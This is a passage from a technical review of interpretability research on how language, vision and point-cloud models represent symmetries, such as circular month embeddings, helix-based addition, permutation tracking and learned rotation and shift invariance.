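Months and chords both have a cycle of twelve steps, so they have the same possible circles, but a different one is the largest. The largest circle for months has frequency 1, while chords form the circle of fifths, in which neighbours are seven semitones apart. The circle of fifths has frequency 5, because at that frequency each semitone is a turn of 150°, and seven of them come to 1,050°, which is only 30° short of three full turns.

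The evidence is weaker for a third case, in which the names of stars and other celestial objects lie on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found the components that rotational symmetry predicts in five of the seven language models they examined. Word embeddings from four astronomy books reproduced the objects' positions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.55.

### The same statistics without a circle

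The circle in the deletion test depends on the embedding having fewer dimensions than there are words. In the simplest version of the theory, an embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce M exactly would also reproduce the zeros. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of width directly by training autoencoders of different widths on twelve features whose correlations followed a cycle, keeping the symmetry of the data the same. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with a ReLU put the features on a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to suppress the interference between them. With twelve, it gave each feature its own axis.

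Real text gave a similar result. An autoencoder that compressed 10,000 words into 1,000 dimensions put the months on a circle, but as Prieto and colleagues widened the network, the months moved towards separate axes. Roman numerals kept their order at greater widths. Weight decay favours the circle because the circle needs smaller weights. Projecting d features onto m principal components requires a total squared weight of m, while giving each feature its own direction requires about d. Limiting the size of the weights similarly favoured waves over the lookup network in modular addition.

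Circles can also form when the inputs have no correlations, as in modular addition. Prieto and colleagues attribute those circles to the task, since the network needs sines and cosines to compute its answer. They found a similar effect in a network that learned to predict the direction from one US city to another. A probe could read the coordinates of held-out cities from its embeddings almost perfectly. Removing the directions that carried the coordinates cut accuracy from 98% to 22%, while keeping only those directions left it at 93%. The shape of a map or circle alone therefore doesn't show whether it came from correlations in the data or from what the task requires.

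Peaks in a frequency spectrum are even weaker evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that number embeddings from transformers, other language models and classical word embeddings all have peaks at the same kinds of frequency. When the researchers removed information from the training data, such as which numbers occur with which words, the peaks remained, although probes read the numbers less accurately.

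### What pair counts leave out

The theory gives a position for each word. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that for the days of the week, not every point on a smooth ring drawn through these positions is meaningful. They moved an early activation of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, around such a ring at a constant speed. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between.

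Nothing they tried filled the gaps between the days. Naming an hour moved a day's position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. In ordinary web text, the activations clustered at the seven days. These results don't contradict Karkada and colleagues, because a cycle of seven words has only seven points, but they mean that the symmetry of seven words is not evidence for a continuous circle of time.

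Pair counts also omit the direction of time. Karkada and colleagues count words before and after a given word equally, so M would be the same if the calendar ran backwards. A model can learn that April follows March only from the order of words.

Context also limits these predictions, because a word embedding is one fixed vector, while a language model revises its activations as it reads, as Gemma does with "May". Karkada and colleagues cite research in which language models learn pair statistics before more complex ones, which may be why the predictions carry over to them at all. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) starts instead from symmetry in the probabilities of the next word. For example, it predicts that prompts about mixing colours will have similar embeddings if they call for the same missing colour, and results from three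 language models were consistent with this. But prompts with the same next word should have similar embeddings even without any symmetry, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry.

Knowing where a circle comes from also isn't enough to know how a model uses it. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B stores the months on a circle but uses ordinary base-10 addition to work out which month is six months after August.

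## Which computations language models run on these shapes

Word-embedding models such as those of Karkada and colleagues put the months on a circle without having to add months. A language model could also form such a circle without computing with it, and GPT-2 may be an example. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports circles for days and months in GPT-2's activations. But GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months. Guessing among the names would give about 7 and 12 correct answers.

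Larger models do much better on these questions. To find out whether the circles contribute to the answers, researchers have edited the activations and checked how the answers change.

### The circle holds the starting day

Engels and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Mistral answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. The researchers then edited the activations at the token for the starting day. They fitted a circle within the five largest principal components, moved the activation to another day's point on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. If the question asks for two days from Monday and the edit turns Monday into Thursday, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

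In the early layers of both models, this edit had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation. The edit stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the question. Engels and colleagues also tried a circle from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a few active parts. At layer 8 of Mistral, edits in the plane of this circle made the new answer outscore the original by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the circle they had fitted to the questions. When they applied both layer-8 circles to layer 6, the autoencoder circle still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted circle had no effect.

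These results are good evidence that the models read the starting day from the circle, but they do not show that the models find the answer by rotation. A lookup table with 49 entries would pass the same tests, because it also has to identify the starting day. Engels and colleagues call the circles the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, which is a stronger claim than the edits can support. They also report that neither model could do plain modular addition, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7), which would be surprising if the models had a general method for adding on a circle of seven points.

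The models also probably do not use the points between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activation for Monday towards Tuesday, as if the circle also recorded the time of day. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation for Wednesday along the circle towards a neighbouring day hardly changed the predicted hour. An equally large edit outside the circle, in the direction that separates late hours from early ones, changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model uses the time of day but stores most of it outside the circle.

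### Adding months in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* follows the calculation beyond the starting month, also in Llama-3.1-8B. Information about the month and the interval reaches the last token of the question. When the researchers swapped in the starting month from another question just before the layer 18 neurons acted on that token, the model gave the corresponding answer more than 95% of the time. Swapping it just after those neurons acted lowered the success rate by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the neurons had already combined the month with the interval.

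If the neurons did this by rotating the circle of months, the circle should be present at that point. Probes found it at the month's token throughout the layers, but at the last token they found it reliably only from layers 22 to 25.

Sums that differ by 12 also distinguish a clock for months from ordinary addition. Three months after June and fifteen months after June are both September, so a clock would represent both results with the same point, while ordinary addition gives 6 + 3 = 9 and 6 + 15 = 21. To see which the model computes, the researchers copied part of its activations from a month question into a prompt of the form "a + b =". The model then tended to output 9 for the first question and 21 for the second. Across all the month questions, the output was never a month, and it matched the ordinary sum more than 60% of the time, counting outputs exactly 100 too high as matches.

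The reverse edit also worked. Copying activations from "6 + 8 =" into a month question tended to make the model answer February, the second month, because 14 is 2 mod 12. These edits succeeded about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without any edit.

The model can even add correctly and still give the wrong month. When it answered a question wrongly, such as twenty months after October, copying its activations into an addition problem produced the right total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. When the interval was at most a year, most errors were on questions that run past December. Moving past December on a circle is no harder than moving past March, so this pattern also counts against the idea that the model uses a clock for months. The evidence is only suggestive, however, because the closely related Llama 3 8B made one error on the 144 month questions that Engels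 and colleagues asked.

Llama-3.1-8B still uses circles to add, but with periods that suit base 10 (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100). The circle with period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so a number's position on it gives its last digit. The numbers 14 and 114 fall at the same point on all six circles because 100 is a multiple of every period. This would explain why some outputs were 100 too high.

The researchers found these circles with probes trained only on ordinary sums, then edited the circles to change the model's answers to calendar questions. For example, setting the circles to 6 instead of 7 should change the answer to "four months after March" from July to June. Such edits worked, but the researchers made the circles ten times larger than normal, so the model may also rely on other information about the total.

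In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the adding. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the layer to zero left it at 86%. The neurons form groups, each of which responds with one of the six periods and writes to the circle with that period.

This is the strongest evidence so far that the shape of a representation need not determine the calculation. The model represents the twelve months on a circle and could add along it as on a clock face, but it converts them to numbers instead. The study covers only one model, though, and others may work differently. It also leaves open how the model turns 14 back into February. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats its own interventions on weekday questions in models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, which answered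 86%, 59% and 77% of the questions correctly. These differences in accuracy are a reason to test each model separately, although they don't imply that the models use different methods.

### Does ordinary addition use a clock?

If Llama answers calendar questions with ordinary addition, we still need to explain how it adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models use the clock algorithm on several circles at once. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in two older open models, GPT-J (80.5% correct) and Pythia-6.9B (77.2%), and in Llama-3.1-8B (98.0%).

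Kantamneni and Tegmark describe each number's activation as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line takes one coordinate and each circle takes two, so the helix has nine coordinates. To test this description, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the helix point for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer. The last column uses as many principal components as the helix has coordinates.

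| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the whole activation. Circles without the line recover 82%, so the circles account for most of the helix's effect. For division, multiplication and the equation, ordinary principal components do better than the helix, which suggests that these tasks use information that the helix leaves out.

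Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced addition through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for a + b, which later layers convert into an answer. At some layers, the nine coordinates of the a + b helix preserved more of the effect of the last token's activation than 27 principal components did.

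But the helix for a + b is weak evidence that the model uses the clock algorithm, because any network that stores numbers on circles and adds them correctly could produce the same helix, including one that uses the pizza algorithm. The two algorithms differ in how they combine the inputs, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate this step. They expect that the model multiplies cosines and sines, but suggest the clock may be only one of several methods it uses together.

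Kantamneni and Tegmark's description of individual neurons is even compatible with the pizza algorithm. They model each neuron's input as a sum of waves in a, b and a + b, plus linear terms. In layers 14 to 18, the neurons rely mainly on the waves in a and b, much like the simple neurons that McCracken and colleagues found in small networks. As in those networks, equal phases would indicate the pizza's disc, and independent phases would indicate a torus. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the phases separately, so comparing them would be a simple way to distinguish the two.

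The fit is also incomplete. A set of 4,587 neurons, about 1% of GPT-J's total, was enough to complete 80% of the sums. Replacing these neurons' inputs with the fitted waves preserved about 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs. The missing quarter could come partly from waves in a − b, which the fit did not allow.

Llama may add differently from GPT-J because its neurons are gated. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one of them through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the results. Suppose one sum follows cos(wa + φ) and the other follows cos(wb + ψ). If we ignore the smooth function, the product is

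½ cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ) + ½ cos(w(a − b) + φ − ψ).

The first term is the wave that a clock needs. The second depends on the difference between the inputs, but it cancels across a group of neurons that share the same φ + ψ and have values of φ − ψ spread evenly around the circle. A gated layer can therefore do the clock's multiplication directly, whereas GPT-J's neurons have to build it from sums.

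*Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that about 17 of the 28 addition neurons divide the inputs in this way on calendar questions. In one of them, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other sum responds when the interval leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. On ordinary sums, both parts of every neuron respond to both numbers, so the same neurons look more like a clock on calendar questions than on ordinary sums.

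### Waves or a collection of rules?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed that language models instead do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron follows a simple rule, such as responding when the first number is even or when the result lies between 150 and 180. When its rule applies, the neuron slightly raises the scores of suitable answers. For 226 − 68, many rules apply at once, and together they give 158 the highest score.

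The researchers first found the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. These parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance, on a measure based on the right answer's score. For each operation, the researchers then took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers and compared the prompts that activated each neuron with the prompts to which a given rule applied. They counted an overlap above 60% as a match, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule.

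Disabling the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. Disabling neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt had a much larger effect. This shows that the neurons matter for the prompts that the rules predict.

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models does not explain the conflict between their accounts. But many of the rules describe how individual neurons follow waves. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave of period 2, and one that responds to numbers ending in 4 or 9 follows the peaks of a wave of period 5. A rule about a range of results has a single broad peak, which could be part of a wave with a long period.

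The parity neurons in *Arithmetic in the Wild* fit both the rules account and the wave account. One responds when an even number and an odd number are added, and the other when two even numbers are added. Disabling both neurons shifts probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This shift could be explained by the loss of two rules or by the loss of the circle of period 2.

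Some of the disagreement is about which operations each explanation covers. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation, and the helix accounts poorly for multiplication and division. Waves could therefore explain most of addition while other operations rely on more varied rules.

The accounts still differ. If neurons with the same period have evenly spaced phases, their sum approximates a smooth function, as Yip and colleagues showed for small networks. The neurons then carry out one calculation together, which a list of their separate rules would miss. If the phases are uneven, the errors should depend on which rules the model learned. Nikankin and colleagues found that prompts with wrong answers had more matching neurons than prompts with right answers, but that those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct result. So a shortage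 of matching neurons doesn't explain the errors, but the result doesn't show whether the neurons combine smoothly.

### Two ways to compose permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on a task with an exact symmetry. The models received up to 100 permutations of three or five objects in sequence and had to give the arrangement after each one. Most experiments started from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model already trained on text. The trained models fell into two groups, even when they differed only in the order of their training data.

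The first group uses what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm. It works because we can group the factors of a product in any way as long as we keep their order. With eight permutations, one step multiplies neighbouring pairs, a second combines the pairs into products of four, and a third combines these into the product of all eight. Each step doubles the number of permutations in each product, so seven steps are enough for 100 permutations.

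The second group of models uses the parity-associative algorithm. These models first work out whether the final permutation is even or odd, which requires only counting the odd permutations in the sequence. This rules out half of the possible answers. They then find the answer among the remaining half by doubling, as in the associative algorithm.

To distinguish the associative algorithm from the parity-associative algorithm, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence, which usually changes the final answer. They then restored the original activations at one layer for every position up to a chosen point. With the associative algorithm, information about the first permutation moves twice as far along the sequence at each step, so they had to restore longer stretches in deeper layers to recover the right answer. With the parity-associative algorithm, restoring stretches of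 intermediate length also recovered everything about the right answer except its parity.

Other tests gave consistent results. In parity-associative models, a linear probe could read the parity from early layers, and some attention heads focused on the odd permutations. In associative models, the probe could read it only at the final layer or not at all.

For three objects, the activations of parity-associative models form a triangular prism near the final layers. Height gives the parity, and each vertical edge joins an even permutation to an odd one. Any one-to-one pairing of even with odd permutations consists of cosets of a two-element subgroup, so the prism combines the sign irrep with part of the standard irrep. Small networks learn the same kinds of features when they multiply permutations.

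The prism also suggests why the second stage is difficult. Suppose the vertical edge records only where a permutation sends object 1. If y sends 1 to 2 and x follows it, we need to know where x sends 2. If x leaves 1 in place, it could be either the identity or the swap of 2 and 3, and the model needs the parity of x to tell which. It therefore cannot combine the edges without also using parity. Li and colleagues found that models carry out this stage in a brittle way, perhaps partly by memorization.

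The difference affects how the models fail. As sequences get longer, associative models start getting the parity and the full answer wrong at the same length, whereas parity-associative models still get the parity right at lengths where they get the full answer wrong. Associative models also tend to stay accurate on longer sequences and reach a lower loss.

Architecture and starting weights most influenced which algorithm a model learned, and model size had little effect. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Models trained first to predict parity learned the parity-associative algorithm, even Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models first trained from scratch to predict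 the next item in documents with a topic structure always learned the associative algorithm, while training on documents of random items had no effect on the choice.

This is some of the clearest evidence that an exact symmetry does not always determine the algorithm. Nobody has described an alternative to the circuit that Wu and colleagues proposed for multiplying permutations, but here both algorithms have been described, and they make different errors. The descriptions are only outlines, and Li and colleagues caution that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient for a model to use either algorithm. The two algorithms also share the doubling steps, so by a coarse enough standard they are versions of the same one.

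### An intervention to separate the accounts of addition

A common test for addition is to keep or remove particular waves. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) does both with models trained on modular arithmetic in several artificial languages. The first version keeps only the average activation and five selected waves, and the second removes only those five. The results confirm that the models depend on a small set of waves. But for addition these are waves in a + b, which clocks and pizzas both produce, so the test cannot distinguish a clock from a pizza.

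A better test would shrink one input's circle without changing the input's angle. As on the twelve-hour dial, this would weaken the clock algorithm's result without changing its angle, but it would rotate the pizza algorithm's result. For 8 + 6 on the circle of period 10, shrinking the 6 towards zero would move the pizza algorithm's last digit from 4 towards 6, the last digit of 8 + 8.

Two other changes would help to detect separate rules.

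| Change | Clock | Pizza | Separate rules with uneven phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the length of one input's circle | Same angle, weaker result | Angle moves towards twice the other input | Some rules stop applying, with no consistent turn |
| Turn one input by half a step | Result turns by half a step | Result turns by half a step | Result turns unevenly or jumps |
| Keep the sum but vary a − b | Equal strength | Weak when the inputs are nearly opposite | Strength varies irregularly |

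A network with independent phases would respond to all three changes as a clock would, so researchers would also need to examine the phases of its neurons. If the rules have evenly spaced phases, they add up to waves, and the disagreement disappears.

The edits should come just before the layer that combines the inputs. For weekdays, Gupta and colleagues found a stepped response when they edited layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and a smoother one when they edited layer 28, so a jump after an early edit could come from the layers between the edit and the addition instead of from the addition itself. Running the test on both GPT-J and Llama would also help show whether gated neurons favour the clock, as ordinary attention seemed to in the networks of Zhong and colleagues.

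## How vision and point-cloud models learn approximate symmetries

Moving or slightly turning a picture of a dog rarely changes its correct label, so object recognition has spatial symmetries. These are looser than the symmetries of arithmetic because large changes can break them. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and a large shift pushes the dog out of the frame. A network can learn these symmetries from photographs that already vary in these ways, or from data augmentation, in which researchers add transformed copies of each training example.

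### Rotated copies in image networks

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) examines InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. Its architecture is designed to handle shifts of the image but not rotations, but it learned ten rotated copies of a neuron that detects curves. If the copies are evenly spaced in angle, rotating the image by 36° makes each neuron respond as its neighbour did before, so the network is roughly equivariant to rotation.

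The neurons of the lookup network for modular addition exchange roles when the inputs shift, just as InceptionV1's ten curve detectors do when the image rotates. Ten activations that swap places this way can be broken down into a constant, an alternating part and four pairs of sine and cosine waves, which together cover all the real irreps of C₁₀. The symmetry allows either ten neurons that each follow one of these waves or ten rotated copies of one detector, and InceptionV1 learned the copies.

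The connections between neurons also rotate. Each curve detector excites detectors in a later layer that have the same orientation and inhibits those that have the opposite orientation. Other circuits remove the dependence on orientation, for example by combining curve detectors into a circle detector.

Olah and colleagues had to look through the neurons to find these families. Some families had missing members, and some copies had slightly different connections. In the middle layers, mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for dog heads facing left and right, largely replaced rotated copies. This is probably because dogs in photographs face both ways but are seldom upside down, so the symmetries a network learns depend on the data as well as the symmetry group.

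To check their understanding, Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half the neurons had 16 rotated copies by design. It learned counterparts of several naturally occurring families, including detectors for curves and for the direction of fur. They had not tried to tune the network and its accuracy was very poor, but they had successfully predicted which features would form.

### Measuring how well networks respect a symmetry

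Inspecting neurons one by one doesn't scale to hundreds of networks. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced a more systematic method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. For each layer, they fitted a map that predicts the activations for a transformed image from those for the original. A layer is equivariant if the map predicts well, and invariant if the map also leaves the activations almost unchanged. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) objects that the method requires fitting a new map for every layer and that its results are hard to interpret.

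Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured instead how quickly the outputs of 410 image classifiers depart from perfect equivariance as a transformation begins. More accurate classifiers had smaller equivariance errors for shifts, rotations and shears. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant to shifts than vision transformers, which don't have this symmetry built in. Larger models, more data and better training methods all reduced equivariance error more than an architectural change designed to reduce it. The correlation doesn't show that equivariance improves accuracy, since better training could improve both.

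Convolutional networks lose their built-in shift symmetry mainly through aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the pixels appears as a coarser one. For example, a wave that repeats six times across a row of eight pixels gives the same pixel values as a wave that repeats twice. If the original moves slightly to the right, the coarser wave moves three times as far to the left. The error disappears when the shift is exactly one pixel, because the coarser wave repeats every four pixels, so moving it three pixels left has the same effect as moving it one pixel right. Tests that use only whole-pixel shifts therefore don't detect the problem. A ReLU can also cause aliasing inside the network, because it adds waves at multiples of the original frequency. It can turn a wave that repeats three times, which eight pixels can represent, into one that also contains six repeats.

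The classifiers' learned equivariance depended partly on their training data. They were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less on medical images unlike anything they had seen. But when a task required handling rotated images, an ordinary network could be trained to do almost as well as networks designed for rotation. A pretrained vision transformer, trained further on rotated handwritten digits, misclassified 1.14% of the test digits, while networks designed for rotation misclassified between 0.68% and 2.28%.

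Researchers are still proposing new measures, as in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026). Such measures give the size of the equivariance error but can't show which computation keeps it small.

### Which symmetries a small transformer learns

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for the computation that transformers use to represent symmetries. This matters in practice because AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, dropped the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold 2, and other scientific models have also moved to transformers trained on augmented data.

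The model is a transformer with two blocks, one attention head per block and about 51,000 weights. Its input is a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions that outlines an object. The model isn't given the order of the points, so reordering them doesn't affect its answer, but it has no built-in invariance to rotations or shifts.

One dataset, 3D Topology, has five classes: a sphere, a torus, a double torus, two separate spheres and two linked tori. The labels remain correct under every transformation in the study. Stretching a torus, for example, leaves its hole in place. The other main dataset, ModelNet10, has ten categories of objects, with each object sampled at 1,024 points. The researchers varied the number of transformed copies per training example. They measured accuracy on transformed test objects and how much the predicted probabilities changed when an object was transformed.

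The symmetries fell into three levels of difficulty. The table adds the number of independent parameters that each group of transformations has.

| Transformations | Parameters | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform scaling | 1 | Easiest |
| Shifts | 3 | Easiest |
| Rotations, with or without reflections | 3 | Easiest |
| Rotations and shifts | 6 | Intermediate |
| Rotations, shifts and scaling | 7 | Intermediate |
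| Linear maps that preserve volume and handedness | 8 | Hardest |
| All invertible linear maps | 9 | Hardest |
| Invertible linear maps and shifts | 12 | Hardest |

Santos-Escriche and colleagues emphasize that the groups in the first five rows preserve angles and those in the last three do not, and they suggest that transformers have a natural affinity for groups that preserve angles. But sorting the groups by number of parameters gives the same three levels. Group size could also explain the pattern, because a fixed number of random copies covers a larger group more sparsely. Size can't be the whole explanation, because on ModelNet10 the network needed more copies to learn rotations than shifts, and both have three parameters. A fair test would use a small group that distorts angles, such as stretching along a single axis.

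Invariance to combined transformations was harder to learn than invariance to each one alone, even though a network that is exactly invariant to rotations and to shifts is also invariant to a rotation followed by a shift. The researchers suggest three reasons: training covers the combinations more sparsely, the transformations place competing demands on the same attention layers, and small errors build up when transformations are combined. Using two or four attention heads helped only slightly, and the heads did not divide the transformations between them.

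### Going beyond the training range

A network could become invariant to the transformations it has seen without learning the symmetry in general. To check for this, Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained on small transformations of ModelNet10 objects and tested on larger ones.

| Transformation | Range in training | Range for extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, with or without reflection | 0° to 90° | 90° to 180° |
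| Shift | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Scaling | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |

The transformer was compared with two other networks of about the same size, DeepSets and PointNet. DeepSets processes each point separately and adds up the results. PointNet has extra modules that can learn to turn an object into a standard position. All three networks handled scaling well. On rotations, the transformer was only slightly less accurate than PointNet, even though it has no such modules. DeepSets did much worse on everything except scaling, and its accuracy on large shifts fell almost to chance.

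All three networks extrapolated worst to shifts, although shifts were among the easiest symmetries to learn within the training range. Under large shifts, the transformer's predictions changed much less than PointNet's and were slightly more accurate. On a dataset of molecules, the transformer also extrapolated less well to large shifts than to large rotations or scalings.

### Three ways to ignore a shift

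A network can become invariant to shifts in several ways. It can use one point as a landmark and encode the positions of the others relative to it. It can subtract the mean of all the points from each one. It can also compare each point only with its neighbours, much as a convolution does.

The landmark and the mean work for the same reason. Let X be the table of coordinates with one point in each row, and let Λ be a table of weights in which every row adds up to 1. Row i of ΛX is then the weighted average of the points that the network subtracts from point i. Now shift every point by t, and let T be the table with t in every row. Since the weights in each row add up to 1, ΛT = T. If the shift leaves the weights themselves unchanged, then

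X + T − Λ(X + T) = X + T − ΛX − T = X − ΛX.

The shift has disappeared, so anything the network computes from this difference is invariant. (The paper prints the transpose of Λ, but the proof needs Λ itself.)

Three points lie on a line at 1, 2 and 6. Using the first point as a landmark and subtracting its position from each point gives 0, 1 and 5, while subtracting the mean gives −2, −1 and 3. Adding 10 to every point changes neither result. But if the shift made the network switch its landmark to the second point, the result would be −1, 0 and 4 instead of 0, 1 and 5. The network must therefore use a landmark rule that doesn't depend on the shift, such as always using the leftmost point.

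An attention layer computes weighted averages whose weights add up to 1, and a residual connection adds the layer's input to its output. If the layer outputs the average with its sign reversed, the result is the input minus the average.

To see which method the trained network used, Santos-Escriche and colleagues examined its first attention layer after training on ModelNet10 with 16 shifted copies of each object. Subtracting the mean requires equal attention to all points, while the convolution-like method requires attention to each point's neighbours. In the examples they show, attention concentrated on a single point, which often stayed the same when the object moved. Across the test set, the attention weights changed little under shifts, and the layer's output pointed away from its input, as subtraction requires.

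Simplified networks trained with residual connections learned 3D Topology and became invariant to shifts, while those trained without them could not do both. We would expect this from the derivation, because a layer without the connection has nothing to subtract its average from.

The evidence for a landmark is good but incomplete. Opposite directions don't guarantee equal sizes, so the layer may not remove the whole shift. If it removed 95%, the remaining error would be 0.075 for a shift of 1.5 and 0.15 for a shift of 3. This growing error could explain why invariance weakens outside the training range. A large shift might also change the landmark.

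The use of a landmark is surprising because the researchers had centred the ModelNet10 objects before shifting them, so subtracting the mean would have roughly restored the original coordinates. The symmetry allows either the mean or a landmark as the reference point, and nobody has explained why training led to a landmark.

### Rotation and scale

Rotations preserve the dot products between points. Attention scores each pair of points with xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product, so rotations and reflections don't change it.

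The exact condition is weaker and requires only that the differences between each point's scores stay the same under rotation. Attention converts those scores into weights that add up to 1, so adding the same amount to all of a point's scores doesn't change its weights. In networks trained with 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention weights stayed nearly the same when test objects were rotated.

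That result is weaker evidence for a mechanism than the landmark was. Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that stable weights and stable score differences are equivalent, so observing both is no more evidence than observing one. A layer that weighted every point equally would pass the same test without using inner products. Stable weights also don't make the output invariant, because the averaged points still rotate with the object. The network must remove that rotation at a later step.

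Much of a transformer's approximate invariance to scale comes from its architecture. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from each list of activations and divides by the standard deviation, so it turns both (1, 3, 5) and (2, 6, 10) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). A residual connection partly undoes this by adding back the activations from before the normalization, which still depend on scale. The trained network reduced this effect in its second block by making the attention output larger than the activations added back to it. If both have size 1 and point the same way, doubling the added activations raises the total by 50%, from 2 to 3. If the attention output has size 10, the total rises by only 9%, from 11 to 12. LayerNorm can't be the only reason that scaling is easy to learn, since DeepSets learned it without LayerNorm.

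Similar components may also help when the output has to move with the input. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained transformers to predict the direction each part of a surface faces, which should turn with the object. The attention weights again stayed nearly constant. The weighted averages turn with the object if these weights are exactly constant and the layer's other learned matrix treats all directions alike. The trained matrix came close to the required behaviour only on the objects in the dataset, so the network had learned a symmetry of its data and not of the whole space.

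The researchers studied only small transformers and point clouds, and they left causal interventions to future work. Adding positional information to the network made little difference on a simple dataset of Tetris shapes, which suggests that the results don't depend on leaving it out.

### A linear map for rotated images

*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) fitted a single matrix to predict how a layer's activations change when an image is rotated by 90°. On artificial images of simple shapes, the matrix explained more than 97% of the variance in the rotated images' activations. The table compares the matrix with the assumption that the activations don't change. The last column gives the share of the variance left unexplained by that assumption that the matrix explained.

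| Images and network | Assuming no change | Learned matrix | Remaining variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, convolutional network | 17.6% | 99.3% | 99% |
| Shapes, fully connected network | 66.8% | 99.8% | 99% |
| Shapes, vision transformer | 95.0% | 98.1% | 62% |
| Galaxies | 90.8% | 94.2% | 37% |
| Blood cells | 77.7% | 88.3% | 48% |

The result is impressive for the two small networks trained on the shapes. The vision transformer reaches 98.1% mostly because its activations were already almost invariant. On real images the matrix helps, but it leaves half to two-thirds of the remaining variance unexplained.

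A matrix that accurately maps an image's activations to those of the image turned by 90° constrains the geometry of the activation space. Four quarter turns restore the image, so applying an exact matrix four times must restore its activations. The space then splits into directions that the matrix leaves fixed, directions it reverses, and planes it rotates by 90°. These correspond to the irreducible representations (irreps) of C₄, the group of quarter turns. The constraint doesn't determine how many there are of each or how strongly an image activates them.

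The matrix relates the activations at one layer and leaves out what later layers do with them, so it doesn't identify a circuit. Clock and pizza networks both place each number on circles, and adding 1 to a number rotates its position on them. A linear map would describe this rotation perfectly in both embeddings without distinguishing the two algorithms.

Knowing the symmetry can still make features easier to find. An ordinary sparse autoencoder may need a separate feature for each orientation of the same object. Erdogan and Lucic trained one to use the same features for all orientations and used the matrix to account for orientation. Classifiers recognized galaxies and blood cells more accurately with its features than with those from ordinary sparse autoencoders, even though their autoencoder generally reconstructed the activations less well.

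### What approximate symmetry costs

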